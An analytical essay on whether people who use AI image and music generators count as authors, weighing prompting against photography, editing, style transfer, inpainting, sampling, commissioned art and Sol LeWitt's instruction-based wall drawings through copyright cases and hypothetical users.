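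In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would like to see vary in a set of pictures. Shown pictures of people at a table with laptops and books, one participant wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted different activities, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. The researchers then estimated how many distinct pictures a set contained, considering only the feature that the participant cared about. For a set of four from Qwen-Image, a recent open generator from China, the estimate works out at about 1.4. By that estimate, choosing one of the four gives the user less than half a bit of choice over that feature, compared with two bits if all four were fully distinct. The conversion is rough because it relies on another model's judgement of similarity, but it suggests that Ben's 800 pictures gave him much less choice than the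 number implies.

The proposed remedy is a system that lets people name what should vary. A language model writes a separate prompt for each picture, and the user can accept the set, ask for another or edit the current one. Across four generators, the system increased variety on the requested feature 2.3 times on average and reduced the match with the original prompt by less than 2%. Naming the feature is a decision, and editing the set is a kind of steering, but the language model still generates the options. One participant, looking at a comic-book panel, asked for "crazy endings that would surprise them", and it would be odd to credit that person with the ending.

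### What better models change

Image generators now follow long instructions far better than those of 2022, and many can change one part of a picture while leaving the rest alone. Following instructions more reliably helps people who specify many features more than those who specify few. If a system carries out each instruction 90% of the time, someone who specifies all 20 features of the poster will get everything right on only 12% of attempts. If the system improves to 99%, that rises to 82%. Ana specified only two features, so both would come out right 81% of the time with the first system and 98% with the second.

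Local editing helps even more. If the system redraws the whole poster whenever Cara asks for a smaller ferry, she may lose the sky she liked. If the rest stays the same, each instruction can settle one feature permanently, and 18 instructions would settle everything that Ana left open. Keeping the rest unchanged takes some engineering. Khanuja and colleagues found that their system could increase variety by replacing a picture instead of editing it, so in training they penalised it for straying too far from the original.

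More controls don't guarantee that people understand them. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) note that recent tools offer local editing and other ways to steer, but users still lack a good sense of why results vary. They watched eight artists and hobbyists try a generator that could turn a sketch into a finished picture. Its "creativity strength" setting determined how far the result could depart from the sketch, and one participant said it would be very helpful to know what the setting meant. Another said of the technical terms, "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing." For someone like Cara, the creativity setting could decide how much of her drawing survives. If she doesn't know what it does, she is in much the same position as the person typing a seed number.

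The evidence on music is older and less encouraging. The songs Casini and colleagues collected often had instructions in square brackets among the lyrics, such as "guitar solo", and some users added chord progressions or exact durations. Long strings of these instructions seemed to have no effect, and sometimes the generated voice sang them. This observation comes from a user's guide to Suno, not a controlled test, and both companies have changed their systems since 2024. Still, it shows that musicians could recently write detailed directions with no assurance that they would make any difference.

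American law doesn't yet account for these tools. The Copyright Office has told the court that Allen's case doesn't concern them, so the ruling may have little bearing on people who work as Cara does. Her claim has become easier to support because she can now make many specific decisions and have the software carry them out.

Better models help Ana's claim much less, since the other 18 features of her poster still come from defaults and chance. They may even give her less to choose from. In Khanuja and colleagues' tests, Qwen-Image matched its prompts better than two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an older generator (0.889 against 0.831 and 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it produced the least varied pictures. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, Ana will increasingly get nearly the same poster when she clicks again.

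A vague prompt could carry more of a person's own decisions if the model's defaults were changed. In *BLK-Assist*, Grimes and Harrison (2026) adapted a FLUX model to the work of a single artist, Adam Dryden, using 75 of his complete pictures and 25 details from them. If Dryden typed "dreamy" into that system, it would fill many of the gaps with his own line and way of composing a scene. It would fill others with what the underlying model had already learned from other people's pictures. Grimes and Harrison describe one artist's case and don't measure how much of his style came through. Even so, Dryden's claim to the result would rest on his years of drawing, and the word "dreamy" would add very little.

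Ana has no such archive, but she can use the new editing tools. If she looked at her poster and asked for an empty promenade, the software could probably make that change in seconds and leave everything else as it was. She would have decided only one more feature, but she would have chosen it after seeing the picture, and she could point to it in the finished poster.

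## Cameras, editing software and sampling

If Ana asks for an empty promenade and gets one, her poster contains something she decided. Photographers, retouchers and music producers can usually point to things they decided in their work too, even though machines do much of the labour. People who think Ana's original four words were enough often compare her to these professionals, arguing that nobody expects a photographer to draw the trees, so Ana shouldn't have to draw the steamer.

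Whether that comparison works depends on what the photographer decides and what comes from elsewhere, and the answer differs from tool to tool. If Ana also types "dreamy retro pop" into a music generator and publishes the song it returns, she has chosen a mood and a genre, and the system has supplied everything else.

### *Oscar Wilde, No. 18*

In 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithography company copied it and put 85,000 copies on sale. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph could not have an author, because a camera merely transfers a person's visible features to a plate and the best thing about the result is its accuracy. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), Justice Miller of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument for this picture. Sarony had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies,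 set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. He made almost all of these decisions before the exposure, and he determined how the cloth would hang without drawing it.

The company's complaint against Sarony was nearly the reverse of the one people make about Ana, although defenders of prompting often say that critics once made the same objections to photography. The company said that the camera added nothing, so the picture contained nothing new for anyone to be the author of, whereas a generator adds almost everything. Sarony won because the plate recorded his decisions, which it could do because the camera was accurate, the quality the company had held against him.

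Miller also quoted the judges in *Nottage v. Jackson*, an 1883 English case about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had arranged for the picture and sent an employee to take it, and the court held that the employee was the author. One judge, Brett, looked for the person who had "actually formed the picture by putting the persons in position". The U.S. Copyright Office used Brett's phrase 140 years later in its letter about Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, concluding that someone who prompts Midjourney does not "actually form" the images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Copyright Office* reproduces the letter at length.

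### The holiday snapshot

A tourist who photographs the seafront with her phone hasn't posed anybody or arranged the light, so she can't rely on the decisions that made Sarony an author. Miller conceded that the company might be right about "the ordinary production of a photograph", and on that question, he wrote, "we decide nothing". Under later law she needs only a little originality, which she gets from the angle, the framing and the moment, even though the phone sets the focus, exposure and colour and the rest of the picture comes from the town and the weather.

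The tourist makes no more decisions than Ana, but the tourist can see the scene on the screen before she presses the button. If a lamp post spoils the view, she steps to the left, knowing that it will leave the frame and roughly what will replace it. Her few decisions therefore settle hundreds of details, most of which she can foresee. Ana sees the effect of "retro" only after the AI has produced its output.

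Suppose instead that the tourist holds the phone above a crowd and presses the button without seeing the screen. Afterwards she likes the picture and keeps it. This is much closer to Ana's case, and most people would still call the picture hers. She at least chose the place, direction and moment, which determined everything in it. But if the phone had taken the picture by itself in her pocket, it would be strange to call her its author merely because she liked it.

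The angle and moment of a photograph are not enough to establish authorship, either. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* cites *Naruto v. Slater*, in which an American court held that an animal cannot be the author of a photograph. A monkey that presses the shutter fixes the angle and moment just as a tourist does, but the tourist's count towards authorship because she chose them, even if carelessly.

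In a letter to the Copyright Office quoted in Patently-O's *Copyright and AI* (2023), Kashtanova's lawyer argued that even a photographer's "most basic selection process" has been enough for copyright, and that her work with Midjourney was more creative than the effort behind many photographs. He was probably right about the effort. Kashtanova described entering "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, and some images took more than a year. The Office didn't dispute this, but answered that there was too much distance between what a Midjourney user asks for and what the system makes. It added that if she had typed the same words into an image search engine, she could not have claimed the pictures it found, however well they matched her vision.

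The search engine comparison is unfair to Kashtanova, as the photo archive comparison was to Ben, because her pictures did not exist until she asked for them. But the lawyer's comparison also has a weakness, because the view a photographer selects appears in the picture, while Kashtanova's pictures show the system's rendering of the words she selected.

A field recording is the musical equivalent of a snapshot. The recordist holds a microphone up to a brass band on the pier, decides how near to stand, and starts and stops the recording. She hasn't composed or played anything, so her claim to the result is small, but she can name the choices it rests on. When Ana asks for "dreamy retro pop," she has no say over the equivalent features of her song.

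### A poster built in layers

Suppose Cara makes a poster from her own photograph of the seafront, using an editor such as Photoshop. The software keeps each change on a separate layer, so she can alter or hide one without affecting the others.

She crops the photograph so that the pier runs off the right edge. She adds a darkening layer, then paints a mask, which sets where the layer applies, so that only the sky gets darker. A litter bin bothers her, so she covers it with paving copied from beside it. Finally, she sets the name of the town in thin white capitals along the sea wall and puts a soft shadow behind them at 40% opacity.

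The software does an enormous amount of calculation here, but none of it involves any taste. For an ordinary layer it works out each point of the picture like this:

result = a × new + (1 − a) × old

Here, a is the layer's opacity, from 0 to 1. If a patch of wall has a brightness of 200 and the shadow has 100, then at 40% opacity the patch becomes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 160. Cara may never have seen this formula, and nobody thinks she calculated several million pixels herself. She doesn't need to, because the same settings always give the same poster and she can watch the shadow deepen as she moves the slider.

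The U.S. Copyright Office drew this contrast in its letter to Kashtanova, which said that artists using editing tools "select what visual material to modify", choose the tool and the change, and take specific steps to control the final image. In 1965, Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the Office, was already asking whether a computer used to make a work was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the expression.

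A multitrack recording resembles Cara's poster, because a producer can shift, mute or replace the bass, drums and voice separately. Ana receives her song as a single recording. She could split it into tracks afterwards and lower the bass, and that decision would be hers, but she would then be starting to do the same kind of work as Cara.

### One click, and the swirls of Van Gogh

Instead of adjusting the colours herself, Cara might click on a filter called "Retro". A simple filter like this is a stored set of adjustments, which might fade the blues, lift the shadows and add some grain. Cara could have made each adjustment by hand, but somebody at the software company chose this combination. If there are 20 filters and she tries them all, her choice contains about 4.3 bits, counted the same way as for Ana's imaginary poster earlier.

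Choosing a filter is the closest equivalent in ordinary editing to a vague style prompt, and Cara has about as much claim to the faded look as Ana has. But unlike a vague prompt, a filter needs a picture to work on. The pier, the crop and the lettering were there before Cara applied the filter, and they remain afterwards.

The picture *SURYAST* takes the filter much further. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over some buildings and gave the photograph to RAGHAV, an app that applies the style of one picture to the content of another. According to Internet and Technology Law, the only other inputs the app needed were a style image, for which Sahni supplied Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number for how strongly to transfer the style. The result shows his buildings and sky in Van Gogh's manner.

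The Copyright Office refused to register it. In July 2023 Sahni appealed to the Office's Review Board. Skadden's *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* (2023) reports that he argued RAGHAV was merely an assistive tool and that his three choices made him the author. IP Update's *Artificial Inspiration* notes that his original application had listed the app as an author alongside him, which was hard to reconcile with that argument. The Board rejected the appeal that December.

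Sahni's company sued in May 2026. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) quotes the complaint, which makes two claims on his behalf. The first is that the photograph settled the "baseline creative elements", including the buildings, the sunset, the large area of sky and their positions. This is a good argument, because a viewer can check it by comparing the two pictures. The second is that he selected Van Gogh's style, with its colour palette, broad brush strokes and curved lines. Those features are Van Gogh's, and the app determined how to apply them to these buildings. Sahni chose a specific painting, so he could foresee much more of the result than Ana could when she typed "retro", but he didn't decide where any stroke would go.

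IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni may have a better case than Jason Allen, because Sahni began with his own work and it is unclear what the Office could ask him to disclaim. It seems he could disclaim the brushwork and keep the arrangement. His lawsuit may never reach that question, though, because he is challenging how the Office made its decision, and a win might only oblige the Office to look at his facts more closely.

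In music, Sahni's counterpart would be a singer who records her own tune at the piano and has a system turn the recording into dreamy retro pop. Her claim to the production would be as weak as Ana's, but the tune in the finished song would still be hers.

### *Rose Enigma*

The Copyright Office took roughly this approach, protecting the arrangement but not the brushwork, with another of Kashtanova's pictures, *Rose Enigma*. She drew a masklike face with roses growing out of the head, gave the drawing to an image generator, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman with cinematic lighting. She claimed the drawing and disclaimed what the system had added, such as the lifelike nose, lips and rosebuds, and the light and shadow. The Office registered the work but limited the registration to her drawing, as far as it remained perceptible in the result.

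That protection is worth more than it sounds. Other people may use the same lighting or give rosebuds the same gloss, but they can't easily print *Rose Enigma* on mugs without also printing the artist's drawing, because the outline of the face and the placement of the roses run through the whole image. Foley & Lardner describes this kind of output as a derivative of the original sketch, so anyone who wanted to use it would need a licence for the sketch. The registration that Allen turned down would have given him much less protection.

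The refusal of *SURYAST* looks hard to justify when compared with the treatment of *Rose Enigma*. Both artists made a picture and had software restyle it, and the artist's arrangement is visible in both results. Some of the difference in outcome is probably due to how they applied, since Kashtanova excluded the machine's work and Sahni claimed the whole picture. The refusal also concerned what the app had added to Sahni's photograph, and he kept his rights in the photograph itself. Somebody who copied *SURYAST* might well be copying the photograph too. But the buildings and skyline are as easy to perceive in *SURYAST* as the stems and rosebuds are in *Rose Enigma*, and it is difficult to see why they should count for less.

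### Where editing turns into generating

Cara covered the litter bin by copying paving from beside it. She could instead have circled the bin and had a generative fill tool replace it with generated paving. Either way, she decided to remove the bin and leave nothing noticeable in its place. The Copyright Office lists removing objects from a scene, along with making actors look older, among the assistive uses of AI. Foley & Lardner reports that protection in such cases depends on how the person uses the system and whether the result captures that person's expression.

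Now Cara circles an empty stretch of beach, types "something nostalgic", and gets a striped puppet booth. She used the same tool in almost the same way, but this time she chose only where the object would go, and the system determined what it would be. For that patch of beach, she is in Ana's position. If she then asks for the booth to be closed, with its shutters down because the season is over, she begins to have a claim to the booth as well.

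Photoshop now contains both editing tools and generators, so you can't tell whether someone is an author from the software they used. Authorship has to be judged separately for each part of the picture, and the size of the part matters. Cara's poster is still mostly hers with a generated booth on the horizon, but it wouldn't be if she had circled four fifths of the frame.

Changes made by hand don't necessarily count as authorship either. Kashtanova retouched some of the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, but Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* notes that the Copyright Office found the changes to a character's lips and mouth too minor to protect. The Office had registered the whole book before it learned that the images were made with Midjourney. It then replaced that registration with a narrower one that covers Kashtanova's text and arrangement but not the images.

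By registering *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, the US Copyright Office accepted that arranging generated pieces within one picture can be authorship too. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, which sells AI image software, made the picture to test how little a person could do and still get a registration. *Cheese and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) describes the process, which took ten minutes. Keirsey started with a prompt for fractured glass, faces in the facets, a surreal pattern of brushstrokes and spaghetti noodle hair, and chose one of the three images the system made. He then marked one region after another for the software to redraw (inpainting), and in more than 35 steps added a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

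The Copyright Office refused the application in August 2024 and registered the work on January 30, 2025. (*U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), in a Harvard law journal, dates the registration to February, when Invoke announced it.) Invoke (2025) explains that it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves. So someone else could presumably copy the third eye onto another face. By then the Office had registered hundreds of works containing some AI material, but according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, this was its first registration of an AI-generated image.

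Keirsey succeeded in ten minutes where Allen had failed after 114 hours, which fits the earlier arithmetic about steering and re-rolling. Choosing one of three starting images settled at most 1.6 bits. If Keirsey then chose between two versions of each region, 35 rounds could have settled up to 35 more, not counting his decisions about where each region went. Invoke's software also stored every region he accepted as a separate layer, so he could show the Office what he had done, which Allen would not do.

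There are reasons not to make too much of this registration. Patry thought the changes slight, and pointed out that few people will have Invoke's tools and legal counsel. Invoke calls the registration a landmark ruling, but no court has considered it, and the company had a product to advertise. Working on 35 regions in ten minutes means spending about 17 seconds on each, which leaves little time to think about details such as the third eye. A registration examiner only needs to find some creative arrangement, but someone asking whose reasons shaped the picture might also want to know the reasons for particular details, such as the melting cheese.

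Even so, Keirsey reworked the output after his opening prompt, which Ana has not done. That prompt was longer than hers but left the composition just as open, and Invoke didn't base its claim on it. If a music generator let Ana replace the second verse of her song, keep the chorus, and then try several endings, she could build up a similar claim, though it would not include her prompt, "dreamy retro pop."

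### What a producer does with a sample

For decades, music producers have sampled other people's finished recordings, copying sounds from them into new recordings, often with changes. The most detailed public description of a single sample may be in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a decision about Madonna's "Vogue" by the Ninth Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court.

The company that owned an earlier dance track, "Love Break", accused Shep Pettibone, who produced "Vogue", of taking a horn chord from it. The defendants denied that he had sampled anything, and the court assumed that he had only in order to decide the appeal. On the company's account, Pettibone's work went like this:

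1. He picked out one horn chord, 0.23 seconds long, from a recording that lasts nearly eight minutes.
2. He filtered out the other instruments playing at the same moment.
3. He raised the chord by a half step, to fit the key of the new song.
4. He trimmed it to make it punchier, lengthened the echo, and added an effect like a cymbal crash played backwards.
5. He copied the chord and shortened one of the copies, which gave him a quick double hit as well as a single one.
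6. He placed the hits in the new song, under and over many other instruments.

Raising a note by a half step multiplies its frequency by the twelfth root of two, an increase of about 6%. Playing a sample faster to raise it by a half step also shortens it by about 6%, but most modern software can change pitch and length separately. The producer has to hear that the chord is in the wrong key, and the computer then does the multiplication.

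A producer who samples a sound also has to decide where to put it. In "Love Break" the single horn hit falls on the fourth beat of the bar, and in "Vogue" it comes half a beat earlier. The horns sound 50 times in "Love Break" and five times in the radio version of "Vogue". If the company's account was right, the tone of the trombones and trumpets still came from the players, but Pettibone chose the key, length, timing and number of the hits. Ana couldn't say when or why anything happens in her song.

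### Needing permission and being an author

The judges in the "Vogue" case had to decide whether Pettibone needed a licence, not whether he was an author, and people often confuse the two questions. He could have been the author of a brilliant arrangement and still owed the owners of "Love Break" money. Someone who licensed an entire song and released it unchanged would not be an author at all.

The Ninth Circuit held that no licence was necessary, because an average audience would not recognise the horns as coming from "Love Break". Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), writing "get a license or do not sample" (Venable, 2016). Under that ruling, sampling even an unrecognisable snippet of a recording without a licence is infringement. One of the three judges in the "Vogue" case would have followed *Bridgeport*. As of 2026 the Supreme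 Court had not settled the disagreement, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2026), so whether an American producer needs a licence for a quarter of a second of horns may depend on where the lawsuit is.

In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and looped it under a new song, "Nur mir". The litigation has lasted more than 20 years. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that sampling without consent can infringe a record producer's rights, unless the sample is so altered that the ear cannot recognise it. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that a sampler may also use characteristic elements of an older work without permission if the new work is noticeably different and engages in a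 recognisable artistic dialogue with the old one, for example as a tribute or a joke. A recognisable sample without that dialogue still risks infringing. The German courts have yet to apply the 2026 ruling to "Nur mir".

These tests all concern what listeners can hear of the old recording in the new one. The European court held that nobody needs to prove that the sampler intended a pastiche. Authorship, by contrast, depends on what the sampler added, so the sampler's decisions matter. If Pelham finally loses, he will have infringed Kraftwerk's rights, but he will still have decided to put that rhythm under that song.

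American law does connect permission and authorship at one point. The Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a new work that uses copyrighted material unlawfully, so an infringing sampler can lose legal rights in what he made. This rule penalizes taking without permission and doesn't determine who made the track. Ana's position is roughly the reverse. If her song copies no existing recording, she may not need anyone's permission to publish it, but that wouldn't mean she had written it.

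### Ben finds a loop

Sampling at its best clearly differs from asking for a genre, but the case of a producer who hardly changes anything is less clear. Musicians record short loops for libraries, which license them for anyone to use. Suppose Ben listens to 800 loops tagged "dreamy" and "retro" and picks one with four bars of drums, bass and electric piano, lasting 9.6 seconds. He repeats it 16 times, fades out the end, and releases the result as his song, which runs for just over two and a half minutes.

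Ben has paid for the licence, so he has permission to use the loop. Unlike Ana, he knew exactly what he was getting, because he heard the loop before he chose it. Choosing a loop also takes some skill, and many producers are admired for hearing the possibilities in a few seconds of somebody else's record.

But the library's musicians made every sound in the song. Ben added only repeats and a fade, which is about as original as listing telephone subscribers in alphabetical order. Another producer could license the same loop and release a nearly identical song next week, and neither would have much ground for complaint. Any admiration for the electric piano should go to whoever played it. Ben is worse off than Ana in this respect, because nobody else has a better claim to her song, but that doesn't improve her own claim. Both accepted a finished piece of music that they had not shaped, though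 Ben at least knew which piece he was getting.

A song built on an unchanged loop can still have authors. Rihanna's "Umbrella" is built on a drum loop that came with GarageBand, Apple's home recording software, but its writers added a melody, words and chords. heise online's *Music Quote Release* describes Pelham as slowing the Kraftwerk rhythm only minimally before looping it, so most of his claim to "Nur mir" has to come from the rest of the song. With only the loop, his claim to authorship would be roughly the same as Ben's.

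Ben can also move away from that position gradually. He might drop the bass for the second verse, or cut the electric piano into single chords, reorder them into a tune the library's pianist never played, and leave a bar of silence before it returns. He gains a claim to each thing he decides, and after enough decisions most listeners would call the song his, though no single one makes him an author.

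Ana could do the same with the song she generated. She could keep only two seconds of the electric piano, lower the pitch, and build something new around them. It would then hardly matter that the sample came from a generator rather than a library or an old record.

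## Commissioned work: whether a prompter is a client or a director

Typing a prompt feels more like briefing a designer than pressing a camera's shutter, because the person describes what they would like and then waits to see what comes back. Suppose Ana had emailed her four words to a freelance illustrator, Mara, who sent her a finished poster a week later. Most people would call it Mara's poster and regard Ana as the client.

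But film directors and many sculptors also leave most of the work to other people, and they aren't usually considered clients. We can't conclude much from comparing prompting to commissioned work until we know which kind of commission a prompt resembles.

### Clients, art directors and studios

A client with a loose brief explains what the work is for and perhaps names a mood. An art director may not draw either, but reviews the drafts and sends notes such as "lose the second boat and drop the town's name to the sea wall". Magazines often credit the art director and the illustrator separately. An artist has even more control when she gives her assistants a finished design to enlarge and has them match every colour to a numbered sample.

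Ana is plainly at the loosely directed end. Ben is harder to place, because his process is more like briefing 200 illustrators, getting four sketches from each, and picking one of the 800 than like reviewing one illustrator's drafts. Companies run logo contests in much this way, and the logo is still the winning designer's work. If Cara can't draw but tells the software to make the ferry smaller and rustier, then keeps that ferry, she is doing an art director's job. If she supplies a sketch, she is closer to the artist with assistants, though the software determines much of how the picture is painted.

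Artists have long put one name on work that several people did. In 1618 Peter Paul Rubens, who ran a large workshop, offered paintings to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton in exchange for a collection of antique sculptures. In his list, he distinguished pictures he had painted himself from one in which Frans Snyders had painted the eagle, and from others that pupils had begun and he had retouched. Rubens evidently thought the buyer should know how much of each picture was his own work.

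### Clients who lost

American courts have often had to decide whether someone who gave directions was an author. The Copyright Office relies on several of these cases in its argument about prompts.

Describing what one wants has usually not been enough to make one an author. One dispute over payroll software involved a woman who had acted as go-between for her employer and the programmers. She told them which tasks the program should perform and how it should sort the data, but she wrote none of the code and knew no computer language. Fletcher (1989), in *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.*, held for a federal appeals court that she was not an author, and compared the supplier of an idea to the supplier of the disk that stores the program. The comparison is unkind, because she, unlike a disk manufacturer, had a lot of say in what the program did, though none in how the code did it.

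Suggestions about details haven't been enough either. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a producer asked an animator for changes to a computer-animated clip and made suggestions, and the court held that this did not make him the creator. The U.S. Copyright Office also cites *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), in which a company gave an illustrator rough outlines and suggestions about colour, style and text. She used some and ignored others, and a jury found that the company was not a joint author. This may be the closest of these cases to ordinary prompting, since prompts often describe colour and style, and generators also ignore some requests.

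Even a client who supplies a drawing may not count as an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder made a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, but an appeals court held that he had contributed only ideas. That seems harsh, because the arrangement of the rooms is a large part of what makes one floor plan differ from another. The ruling is also a problem for Cara, whose claim rests partly on a sketch. Her claim is stronger than the builder's if viewers can still see her drawing in the poster, as they can see the artist's drawing in *Rose Enigma*. If she only scribbled a box marked "boat" and a line for the pier, her claim is about as weak as his.

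### A sculpture for Christmas

The Supreme Court described an author as the person who translates an idea into a tangible expression. The case involved a client who had decided far more than Ana did. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a charity for homeless people in Washington, wanted a modern Nativity scene for a Christmas pageant. Its members had already chosen the subject, a life-sized homeless family huddled on a steam grate, and the title, *Third World America*. They commissioned James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, to make it.

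When Reid sketched the family sitting up, the charity's Mitch Snyder pointed out that people on grates lie down to keep warm, and Reid's later sketches showed them lying down. Reid proposed suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but the charity insisted on a shopping cart. The charity also built the base, with the grate and steam equipment.

Both sides registered the copyright. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that Reid, who had used his own tools and worked without close supervision, was an independent contractor, so the charity could not claim authorship as his employer. The Court left open whether the charity was a joint author. The U.S. Copyright Office reads the appeals court's opinion in the case as holding that detailed suggestions and directions are not enough. That reading is incomplete, because the same judges thought the charity might well qualify as a joint author,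 having built the base as well as directed the work.

No court decided the point. Reid and the charity settled on terms that named Reid as the author and gave him the rights in three-dimensional copies, while the two shared the rights in two-dimensional ones. The charity has a good claim to have decided the posture and the cart, and Reid has a good claim to have decided the faces, the hands and the folds of the blankets. A contract that divides the rights fits this better than a ruling for either side would have.

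### Directors who might have won

James Andrien, a real estate agent in New Jersey, did better with his map of Long Beach Island. He had collected existing maps, surveyed the island himself for landmarks and fishing sites, and worked out the scale by driving between intersections and reading his odometer. He took all this to a printing firm, where Carolyn Haines photographed the maps to bring them to one scale, typed a label for each street and pasted everything together. Andrien testified that she did so "with me at her elbow practically", for about an hour almost every day over three weeks.

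The trial judge held that the printing firm, specifically Haines, had made the map, because Andrien had done none of the layout. The Third Circuit's *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reversed that decision, reasoning that poets keep their copyrights even though they don't run the printing presses. The Copyright Office's test of mechanical transcription comes from this ruling, and by Andrien's account, Haines's work was mechanical transcription. A representative of the printing firm had cast some doubt on that account, and the court sent the case back without deciding which version was true.

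In *Lindsay v. Titanic* (1999), a documentary maker, Alexander Lindsay, claimed to be the author of underwater footage of the wreck, though he had not dived to it or operated the cameras. He said he had drawn storyboards with specific camera angles, planned the lighting, briefed the crew daily, and checked the footage against what he had wanted. A judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim, holding that a person with that much control could be an author if the film duplicated his conception of it. At that stage the judge had to assume that Lindsay's account was true. The case therefore shows that directing others can make someone an author, but the ruling did not decide whether Lindsay was one.

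The photographer Napoleon Sarony may have been a director too. Allen's lawyers cite a 2004 article in which the law professor Christine Haight Farley writes that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the Supreme Court did not consider any such help when it ruled for him, which is a fair reading of the ruling. But if Farley is right, the standard example of a photographer as author is partly an example of someone directing other people.

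In most of these cases, people who leave the physical work to others count as authors of the features they decided, as long as the others had little left to decide about those features. The Third Circuit's wording also rules out any process that needs "highly technical enhancement". Taken literally, that can't be right, because building one of Calder's enormous steel sculptures takes a lot of technical skill, and that skill doesn't make the metalworkers its authors. The question should be whether the people doing the work make choices that show in the result.

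Contributing a lot to a work isn't enough to make someone its author either. Kleinfeld (2000), in *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, rejected a consultant's claim to be a co-author of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed had rewritten scenes and coached actors, but Lee was free to ignore all his contributions. Ana, by contrast, has complete power to accept or reject the poster but contributed almost nothing to how it looks.

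The U.S. Copyright Office also distinguishes hiring a person from prompting a system because a client can oversee and understand what a human artist is doing. This distinction fits the version of Midjourney that Allen used better than it fits current systems with local editing. The Office adds in a footnote that if the software's role became purely mechanical, this would raise questions about how useful AI was for creative expression. This is a good point, because a generator that added nothing of its own would return Ana an almost blank sheet, and she would have to start making decisions.

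### Sol LeWitt's instructions

The American artist Sol LeWitt's wall drawings are an extreme case of authorship by instruction. From 1968 onwards he devised more than a thousand of them, and other people drew many of these from his written directions. In 2008, the year after he died, the museum MASS MoCA in Massachusetts opened an exhibition of 105 of the works, which a large team of artists and students had drawn on its walls. Visitors go there to see LeWitt's work, although he wasn't alive to correct the drawings.

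In a 1967 essay, LeWitt wrote that execution can be a formality in conceptual art because the artist makes all the plans and decisions beforehand. Taken alone, his line from the same passage, "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art", could also describe Ana's approach. His instruction for *Wall Drawing 118* (1971) shows the kind of planning he meant.

| LeWitt's instruction | What it settles | Ana's prompt on the same point |
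|---|---|---|
| Use any continuous stretch of wall | The kind of surface, though not its size | "Travel poster" settles the kind of object |
| Use a hard pencil | The tool, and so thin grey lines and no colour | "Retro" narrows the colours without picking any |
| Place fifty points at random | How many points there are, though not where | Nothing about what the picture contains |
| Distribute the points evenly | No clusters and no bare patches | Nothing about the layout |
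| Connect all the points with straight lines | Every line in the drawing | Nothing about how the parts fit together |

LeWitt's instruction to connect each of 50 points on a wall to every other point calls for 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 lines, since each line joins two points. The people drawing choose a height and a distance along the wall for each point, 100 numbers in all, and then decide only how to handle the pencil. Anyone with enough patience could check the finished wall and find a missing line. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake in carrying out a prompt for something "dreamy", a word with no counterpart in LeWitt's instruction.

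Two teams that follow the instruction will still produce different drawings, and the Copyright Office treats that kind of variation as evidence that a prompter lacks control. LeWitt didn't mind it, and wrote in 1971 that each person draws a line differently and that the artist does not foresee what the drafters contribute. So variation can't by itself rule out artistic authorship. What matters is how much stays the same. Two versions of *Wall Drawing 118* have the same dense web of lines, which is what people come to look at, and LeWitt chose to leave the rest open. Two posters from Ana's prompt might share only a mood and a rough period.

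Some of LeWitt's instructions are looser. For *Wall Drawing 46* (1970), he specified vertical lines that are not straight, do not touch, and cover the wall evenly. The drawing's look depends heavily on the drafters' hands, and LeWitt has only a weak claim to have authored any particular wobble in a line. But he still decided the lines' direction, their spacing and where they stop.

LeWitt also wrote that a wall drawing is the artist's work as long as the drafters don't violate the plan, and that it becomes theirs if they do. Ana's plan is so loose that a drafter could hardly violate it without ignoring her request altogether.

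LeWitt might get less recognition under copyright law than in museums, because a rule for connecting points looks a lot like a method, which copyright doesn't protect, but his standing as an artist doesn't depend on copyright.

### When the fabricator wants the credit

Human assistants can object when someone else is credited with their work. Daniel Druet, a French sculptor who had worked for the Grévin wax museum in Paris, made wax figures for the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan, including the kneeling Hitler of *Him* and the Pope John Paul II lying under a meteorite in *La Nona Ora*. Druet said Cattelan's instructions had been vague and that he himself was the author. He sued Cattelan's gallery, Perrotin, and the Monnaie de Paris, which had exhibited the works, for several million euros.

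In July 2022 a Paris court declared Druet's claims inadmissible, mainly because he had not sued Cattelan personally. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Cattelan was the sole author. The judges did remark that Cattelan alone gave the precise directions for staging the figures, including their position in the exhibition space and the emotions they were meant to provoke, and that Druet claimed no part in those choices.

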